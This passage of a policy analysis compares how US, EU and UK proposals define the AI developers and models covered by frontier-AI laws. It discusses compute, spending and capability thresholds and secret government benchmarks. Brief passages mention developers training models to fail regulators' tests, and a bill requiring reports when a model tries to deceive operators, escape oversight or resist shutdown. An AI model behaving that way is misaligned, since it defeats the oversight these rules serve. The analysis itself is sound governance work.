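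The long window also keeps companies in their tier after they cut spending. A developer that spends $100 million a month throughout 2026, and nothing before or after, remains large until 1 April 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would stop covering it at the start of 2028. The longer coverage makes sense if the company still has the models it built with that money.

### What counts as development spending

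The bill counts money paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the company treats the cost in its accounts or tax returns. A company that buys $900 million of chips to train models might spread the cost over five years in its accounts and record only $540 million in the first three. Under the bill, the whole $900 million counts when the company pays it or becomes liable for it.

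The definition is much less helpful if the company uses those chips half the time to serve customers. The cost must be "attributable" to development, so $450 million seems the natural answer, but the bill has no rule for dividing shared costs. A company could argue that it bought the chips mainly for customers and trained models on them only when they were idle. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce several powers, including the power to raise the thresholds, but does not expressly let that official decide how to divide costs.

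The definition is also broad, because it covers artificial intelligence in general. A carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving cars and also trains one frontier model could be a large frontier developer. The broad definition avoids some arguments about which projects count as frontier research, but it makes spending a worse guide to what the company's frontier model can do.

Spending on security and evaluation also counts. A developer with $950 million in other AI spending would enter the large tier if it spent $50 million on protecting its model weights and testing for dangerous abilities. This slightly penalises safety work by companies near the threshold. The sponsors may have accepted this because excluding such spending would encourage companies to relabel ordinary engineering as security.

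Spending on AI development is harder to check than total revenue because an auditor has to judge what the money was for. It is probably easier to check than the market value of a single training run, since a company keeps records of what it paid.

### Duties in each tier

| Under the FRONTIER Act | Frontier | Large | Very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
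| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Pay for an annual audit of whether the company follows its framework | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee | | ✓ | ✓ |
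| Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate | | | ✓ |

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A licensed organisation separately assesses whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. The organisation reports at least every six months and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

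The federal bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation in every tier and counts each day as a separate violation. A small developer that reports an incident ten days late could therefore owe up to $10 million. A court could impose far less, but the maximum is severe for a company with few sales. The state laws do not impose such fines on smaller frontier developers.

Emergency orders do not depend on a developer's size either. The Secretary can restrict any frontier developer's model, including one it uses only internally, after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days, a final order lasts 90, and renewal requires a new finding. This partly addresses the concern about cheap but dangerous models, since a company cannot avoid an order by spending little. However, the orders still cannot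 cover a model below 10^26 operations.

### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had used a revenue test only a month earlier. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, the same figure the states use. The draft also incorporated several bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI education and fraud, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

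The change reclassifies two types of company. Suppose a developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, has annual revenue of $600 million and spends $200 million a year on AI. It was a large frontier developer under the draft but is only a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, because its AI spending over three years is $600 million. A developer with such a model, annual revenue of $40 million and AI spending of $500 million a year was only a frontier developer under the draft but is a large one under the Act.

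The change also reduced the number of companies subject to the most frequent outside review. The June draft would have required every large frontier developer to have an independent audit twice a year. The July bill requires large developers to have an annual audit, and requires a six-monthly assessment only for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The federal bill would also override the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. California currently requires the first company to publish a safety framework. The bill would end that requirement, even though the company has far more revenue than many companies in the bill's large tier. Ability to pay seems a weak justification for this, since a company with $600 million in annual sales can afford to write a framework.

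### How "or" differs from "and"

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed covering developers of models that need more than 10^25 training FLOP if the developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested a mix of computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, revenue and research spending, but gave no figures.

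The table applies Anthropic's figures to four invented companies, joining the figures first with "or" and then with "and", and compares the results with those under the federal bill. Each company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its annual revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years. All its revenue comes from AI, and all its spending counts under both definitions.

| Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Anthropic's test, with "or" | The same figures with "and" | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
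| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800 million | $200 million | Covered | Not covered | Frontier |
| $5 million | $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Frontier |
| $100 million | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered | Large |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | Covered | Covered | Very large |

Anthropic's figures cover three of the four companies if meeting either figure is enough, but only one if a company must meet both. Requiring both exempts the company with $800 million in revenue, which sells a lot of AI without doing much expensive research, perhaps because it relies on published methods. It also exempts the company with $5 million in revenue, a laboratory that has investors but hardly any customers.

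Coverage also depends on the amounts. The company with $100 million in revenue falls outside Anthropic's test but within the federal bill's large tier, because its spending of $400 million a year adds up to $1.2 billion over three years.

Using "or" seems to suit the usual purposes of a size test better than "and". A company that either earns $800 million or spends $1.5 billion can afford auditors and security specialists. The best argument for "and" is that a laboratory without sales depends on its investors and could run out of money quickly. That might justify giving the laboratory more time to comply, but it's a poor reason to exempt it from publishing a safety framework.

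Lawmakers could also require a company to meet a minimum number of tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, requires at least two from a list that includes $500 million a year in AI research spending, $500 million in AI revenue, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, training compute above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees. A company could meet this scale requirement through revenue and headcount, without training a very large model.

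Anthropic's proposal has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act but no lower tier, so each covers some companies that the other doesn't. A company that earns $600 million a year from AI and whose best model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have all the duties in Anthropic's proposal and none under the FRONTIER Act. A small company with a model above 10^26 FLOP would have none of the duties in Anthropic's proposal, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish reports and report incidents.

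### The leaked draft and OpenAI's blueprint

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a threshold that the investor David Sacks criticised as too low. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The draft therefore probably kept some version of the framework's revenue or spending test, although Cimino added that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

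Safety advocates mostly criticized the draft's duties rather than its scope. They objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. That promise did not concern which companies the bill would cover.

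OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the blueprint would put recent and pending state laws into federal law, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied the state definitions along with the duties, the test would be 10^26 operations, with $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier tier. OpenAI's lobbying in Massachusetts is consistent with this approach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* says OpenAI objected to a state bill that Anthropic supported, recommended annual audits like those in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight".

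### What each company stands to gain

Anthropic is well above both of its proposed limits on size, so it would be covered whichever Congress chose. Its commercial interest is in which rivals would also be covered. A 10^25 threshold would bind competitors that sell strong models trained with less compute, and covering companies that exceed either size limit would bind well-funded laboratories before they have much revenue. But the size limits would exempt many smaller rivals, so the proposal is not simply a way to burden start-ups.

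*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's business interests shaped the leaked draft. The main evidence for this is the draft's limits on the government's power to block a model, which would benefit every large developer. The scope provisions are weaker evidence, since a company that only wanted to protect itself would have little reason to propose a compute threshold ten times lower than the one in existing state laws.

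OpenAI would save money if federal law copied the rules it already follows in three states. It gains less from the revenue test itself, which it easily meets. A new laboratory with billions from investors but few sales could stay in the lower tier while competing with OpenAI for researchers and customers. In that respect, a spending test would suit OpenAI better.

No plausible revenue or spending threshold would exclude Google, because its parent company, Alphabet, is far above all of them. Lower thresholds could help Google by raising costs for the smaller AI developers it competes with. But Google also rents computing power to some of those developers and could lose business if the higher costs slowed their growth.

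## Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once a model is shown or judged able to do specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Compute, revenue and spending tests instead measure a developer's resources. The US government adopted a capability trigger in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, but it keeps the exact threshold secret.

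### Absolute tests, relative tests and official judgement

Under an absolute test, a law covers any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, however capable other models are. A Senate bill that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill also covers systems that combine several models, which would include Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are dangerous only together.

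Under a relative test, a law covers a model that matches the best current ones. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard works this way, and the British government's promise to regulate "the most powerful" models suggests a similar test. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark".

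Absolute and relative tests give different results over time. Suppose that in 2026 only the best model can find serious flaws in banking software, and by 2028 fifty models can. An absolute test for that ability would then cover all fifty, while a relative test would cover only the best few. A relative test would also cover the best models even if none of them could do anything dangerous.

Under the third form of trigger, an official named in the law judges which models qualify, using the kind of evidence the law specifies. This lets the government respond quickly to abilities that nobody foresaw, but a company cannot tell from the law alone whether its model is covered.

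### Why test abilities at all

Compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are a proxy for its risk. A capability trigger depends on the abilities directly, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with little compute and exempt a very large model that is harmless.

A developer might use distillation to build a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that can write working cyberattacks. The model would be below both the EU and American compute thresholds, but an absolute test of hacking ability would cover it. The test would still cover such a model if better training methods cut the compute needed by another factor of ten.

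In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos, the model that prompted the executive order, had exceptional hacking abilities. Epoch AI's data for May still listed no Anthropic model above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator relying on such outside estimates could not have told whether a compute threshold covered Mythos, but a test of its hacking ability would have shown the danger directly.

### Someone has to test first

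The most obvious problem with a capability trigger is that nobody knows whether the law applies until someone tests the model. A small company may lack the staff to run a serious test of weapons knowledge, and may have no reason to think it should run one. Even a large developer can't be fully sure until training ends, which is too late for a duty to protect the model's weights during training.

The usual response is a two-stage design. Compute or spending determines which developers must test their models, and the test results determine what else those developers must do. Heim and Koessler propose a design of this kind, with compute as the first filter.

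The choice of first stage affects which models get tested. With a compute filter, every developer would test its large models, but a company like OpenAI might not have to test a small one like o1-mini. With a spending filter, a rich company would test all its models, including small ones, but a company that trained one large model cheaply might test nothing. A law could use both filters and require testing if either one applies. It would still miss a dangerous model that a small company trained with little compute, unless the compute threshold for testing was very low.

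A low threshold is easier to justify for testing than for heavier duties, provided the tests take little time and money. A government could supply a standard set of automated tests that a small developer can run in a day, and reserve expert testing for models that score highly.

Existing state laws contain a weak version of the second stage, because they require safety frameworks in which each large frontier developer chooses its own capability triggers. The federal FRONTIER Act would give the government more say by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

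A law can also combine compute and capability tests in a single stage. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier U.S. Senate bill, would have covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations and the model was either broadly capable or designed for outputs in fields such as biology or cyber capabilities. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the capability condition could only narrow the bill's coverage. A dangerous biological model trained with 10^24 operations would not have been covered.

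### Results depend on how hard the testers try

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Testers may get much better results if they give the model tools, fine-tune it or let it try many times.

Repeated attempts alone can make an enormous difference. If a model has a probability p of completing an attack on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

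1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, but an attacker needs only one success and can often tell when an attack has worked.

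A law can partly address this by specifying the testing effort, such as how many attempts testers must allow, which tools they must provide, and whether they must test a version without the usual safeguards. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" in Warner's bill also covers abilities that appear only after someone modifies the model. This makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune, but it makes it harder to predict which models the law covers, since almost any capable model could become dangerous with enough extra training. A limit on the cost of the modification would help, for example by counting only abilities that a skilled team could bring out for less than $1 million.

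### Developers may test less or show less

If a high score on a capability test leads to burdensome duties, a developer has a reason to skip the test or run it badly. The developer could also train the model to fail the specific questions regulators use, which is one reason Heim and Koessler consider compute harder to game than a benchmark.

The simplest way to remove a developer's incentive to avoid testing is to make it compulsory above some level of compute or spending. Someone other than the developer can also run the tests. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to fail them, which is a good reason to classify at least part of a government benchmark.

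Outside testers still depend on the developer for access. A company could submit an early version of the model and improve it afterwards, or withhold the tools that make it most effective. A regulator can reduce this risk by testing the version that customers will use and retesting it after major changes. This would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

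### Benchmarks go out of date

A benchmark is useful only while it separates dangerous models from the rest. Once nearly every new model scores 90%, a threshold of 80% covers almost all of them, including some that pose no particular danger. The questions can also leak into training data, so that a model scores well from memory without having the ability being tested.

Regulators can replace the questions and change the passing score, but companies then lose some of the certainty a fixed test gave them. A relative test avoids part of this problem because it ranks models against one another, though it still needs questions difficult enough to separate the best models. Perhaps the best compromise is to define the dangerous ability in law and let a technical body choose the tests, so that the tests can improve while the legal standard stays the same.

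### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

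Their first task was to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other advanced cyber tasks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no further definition, such as a compute threshold, revenue test or list of dangerous tasks, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that the order leaves the term undefined. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would apparently not qualify.

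The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA. It is slightly unclear whether this means the director sets the threshold or decides whether each model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, interprets it as both. This is probably right, since the order names nobody else to decide on individual models.

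The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

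The 30 days of government access come before release to the trusted partners, who receive the model before the public does. A developer could give the government access for all of September, give its partners access for all of October, and release the model publicly in November. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing of that draft in May.

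Designation can also make a model more useful to the government. The order directs officials to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, which partly explains why the order focuses on hacking.

### How voluntary the order is

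The order does not require developers to submit a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident. It expressly bars using its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court and no procedure for contesting a designation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the category. That difference would matter little if designation led only to a request the developer could freely refuse.

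The Center for American Progress argues that developers can't freely refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export-control rules. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has used almost the same phrase.

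I think that description is fair for the summer of 2026, though the pressure came from the government's other powers, not from the order. That pressure also makes the definition more important, because a company may feel unable to refuse the government's request once its model is designated, even though the order doesn't let the agencies compel it to comply.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. The announcement was about the framework, so it doesn't show that the NSA had also finished the benchmark due at the same time.

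Officials showed the framework to selected companies the next day but did not publish it. Most of what is known about the criteria comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

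If this report is accurate, the framework applies a relative test (state-of-the-art capabilities) and an absolute one (national security risks), and leaves officials to judge both. A model would have to meet both tests, so a dangerous model well behind the best would not be covered. National security risks could also include biological weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark would not measure.

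The closed-source condition is unrelated to capability. According to Axios, the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption as covering lower-cost open models, which may be narrower. Either version fits poorly with the purpose of a capability trigger, because early testing is arguably more valuable for an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw after release.

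The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese developers were advancing rapidly. That concern is a stronger reason to keep the review short than to exempt a model regardless of what it can do.

Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This should make the results more accurate, but companies will get them late.

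### Companies cannot see the line

The government shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios, so a company planning a model may not know what level of hacking ability would bring it under the framework. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that can't tell whether it is covered has to decide whether to plan for a delay that may not happen.

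Smaller companies have the least information. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, which have seen the rules. The framework was still unpublished as of 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as an open question.

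The administration has said little in reply. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so some companies that haven't seen the criteria may have nothing to prepare for, but they can't be sure until they see them.

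Secrecy is much easier to defend for the test questions than for the standard. Publishing the questions would help developers train models to fail them, and might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a typical company's network without human help. The confidentiality rules and the criteria for trusted partners need even less secrecy.

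Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives the decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

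This proposal would add some time and cost, but it could make the decisions more accurate without revealing the questions. It would not help a company predict whether its next model will be covered. The government would need to publish at least an outline of the threshold for that.

### The Center for AI Policy's four tiers

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, had proposed a more explicit trigger two years earlier in its *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the *RTFB* commentary describes as follows.

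| Tier | Which systems belong in it | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, any system below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 FLOP or more | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
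| Extremely high concern | Systems beyond the high-concern tier | Further countermeasures |

The design has two stages, using compute to determine which developers must test their systems and capability to determine which need permits. A developer whose system scores 80% on any of the specified benchmarks must stop training and report to a new federal agency. A system falls into the high-concern tier if it meets either an absolute test or a relative one. A frontier model would need permits even if nobody had found a dangerous ability in it, on the grounds that its risks were not yet fully understood.

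The testing threshold is low. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000. DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 3.3 × 10^24, would have needed monthly tests, although it is well below the EU and California thresholds. The draft therefore handles cheap models better than those laws do, but it also places duties on many more small developers.

A fixed threshold of 80% is clear, but a model just below it can reach it by chance. Suppose a model can answer 78% of all possible questions of a certain kind, and each monthly test uses a new random sample of 100. The model has a little over a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 80% on any one test, and a better than 90% chance of doing so at least once in six months, even if it does not improve. A larger test, or a second test to confirm the result, would reduce this problem.

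The *RTFB* commentary also objected that developers would have to include final benchmark scores in a plan registered before training, when they could only guess at the scores. It added that the agency would judge permit applications against broad criteria, including the applicant's reputation, so a company might pay for an expensive project without knowing what would secure approval. The draft had a fast track for narrow systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. The commentary argued that access should depend mainly on what a system can do, since a developer's stated purpose does not limit the underlying model.

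The draft requires the agency to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. According to the commentary, the draft should also require the agency to relax thresholds that have become unnecessary. This matters particularly for benchmark thresholds, because ordinary models will eventually pass tests that only dangerous models passed at first.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a new model bill that first exempts developers of narrow AI and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion buys about 1,400 times the compute at which the group's 2024 draft began to require tests. The new bill would exempt almost every small developer, but it would be much less able than the earlier draft to catch models that are cheap to train.

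### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities imposes much lighter duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9477*, 2026).

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Representative Moran, 2026) is a bill that gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary then designates the models and developers that the law covers. The Secretary uses judgement in doing so, but must consult outside experts, act through regulations and give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that the bill makes reportable. Companies should therefore be able to see the criteria, unlike those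 for the executive order.

A covered developer has to report within seven days if it knows or reasonably believes that one of its covered models:

- could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure
- could materially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- has shown, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up advanced AI research, with serious implications for security or public safety
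- has tried to deceive its operators, escape oversight or resist being shut down

The list also includes thefts of model weights and some near misses. A developer must report a weapons or hacking capability even if nobody has used it to cause harm, so the government could learn of a danger before an attack. The bill exempts some misbehaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, but it does not exempt weapons or hacking capabilities.

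The bill does not expressly require developers to test their models. A company that never looks for a weapons capability may never "know" that its model has one. The Secretary can demand records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. But records are of little use if the company ran no tests. The Secretary could perhaps require testing through regulations, though a clear duty in the bill would be safer.

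The bill bars courts from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Governments can't use the information to regulate that developer either, except to enforce the reporting law or to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. These protections should make companies more willing to report what they find, but they give companies little reason to look for it.

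Under the bill, a company that substantially modifies a covered model becomes a covered developer if the Secretary determines that the change causes the model to meet a threshold. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this test doesn't depend on how much compute the company used. That suits a capability trigger, since a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous ability. But the wording is awkward, because it applies only to models that are already covered, most of which will already have met a threshold. A company that made a previously harmless model dangerous would more likely fall under the general rule for anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model, and only after the Secretary had designated the new version.

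## Naming or designating individual companies

A government can also regulate frontier developers individually, without relying on a general threshold. A legislature can write a company's name into a statute. It can give an authority published criteria for designating companies, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would. Or officials can choose the companies themselves and deal with them by agreement or letter.

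These methods leave companies in different legal positions. A company named in a statute stays covered until the legislature amends the statute, even if the company stops training large models. A designated company can argue that it doesn't meet the criteria, while a company that receives a letter may have no criteria to dispute and may not know whether its competitors received one too.

In 2024 the British government promised a law covering a few AI companies, but it has not produced one. It still relies on agreements with developers, although it could copy its existing law for designating companies in digital markets.

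### The British definition of frontier AI

In a discussion paper published before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". The declaration governments signed at the summit used the same comparison, but also included some narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

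As a legal test, this definition would be fixed if "today" means November 2023, and relative if it means the day someone applies the test. The ambiguity did no harm at a summit, where governments only had to agree on what to discuss, but a company subject to the test would need to know which meaning applied.

The Conservative government came closer to a usable test in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It suggested that binding duties might eventually apply to the few developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. The first thresholds could combine training compute with capability benchmarks in risky areas, and the government would revise them as the technology changed. The response gave no figures and did not specify whether a model would have to exceed both thresholds or only one.

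The government said it would legislate only once it understood the risks better. It lost the general election that July.

### What became of Labour's bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This indicated roughly how many companies Labour expected to regulate, but not how a law would pick them. Labour could have kept the promise by listing companies by name, setting a high compute threshold or creating a power to designate companies.

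The King's Speech on 17 July 2024 was slightly more cautious. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, quotes the government's plan to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying briefing notes described each planned bill but included none on AI, as Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* pointed out at the time.

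In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation in 2025 would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. No such bill appeared that year, and ministers began to discuss a broader one that would also cover copyright. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included neither bill, and IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy and AI governance, called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had instead put AI provisions into bills on other subjects, such as one that lets businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

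Ministers sounded more willing to legislate that autumn, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. A government spokesperson quoted in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. But ministers had trouble agreeing how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

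On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "we will legislate wherever necessary". In his statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced no frontier AI bill but said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords.

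The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) provides for designating "critical suppliers" to the organisations it regulates, such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan told MPs that size was an imperfect proxy for risk, so the bill could also cover small suppliers that essential services depend on.

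In mid-October the government tabled a new clause that could extend this power to AI developers. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a developer anywhere in the world might count as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and sanction it if it refused. Smith opposed the clause and complained that Parliament had almost no time to examine it.

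If Smith reads the clause correctly, it would select developers by who depends on them. It could cover a company whose unremarkable model is used in a power station, but might not cover a laboratory whose far more dangerous model isn't used by any essential service. This approach makes sense for protecting power stations, but it would be a poor substitute for the law Labour promised.

The clause had not settled the wider question by 18 November, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed included missing risk thresholds, no statutory power to access models, and no power to halt their deployment.

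Less than three weeks later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law altogether. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

As of 7 December 2026, the government has published no draft of the bill it promised in 2024, so nobody can say which companies it would have covered. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on AI in 2023 and again in 2025. His bill would have set up a general AI authority and did not single out frontier developers.

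### Would a British law cost Britain access?

Reynolds's main worry was that Britain could pass a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A developer that dislikes a British rule can stop selling in Britain or delay releasing its models there. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

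Smith cites some evidence on the size of this risk. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a frontier AI law and the UK does not, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough estimate of the share of releases that developers might delay or withhold because of such a law. The EU's stricter rules on other matters, including digital markets, may also account for some of the difference. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK even without such a law, so much of the delay seems to have other causes.

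Reynolds has a stronger case on early access. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation, and Constantin cites a report that officials fear a new regulator could make the institute lose early access to American models. In October, when the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models, Narayan said that keeping this access had taken weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government.

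But this dependence is also an argument for a law. A government that needs a company's voluntary cooperation before each release is in a weak position to tell the company to stop one. Under an agreement, the developers that the government most needs to examine can also negotiate the terms of the examination.

### The digital markets model

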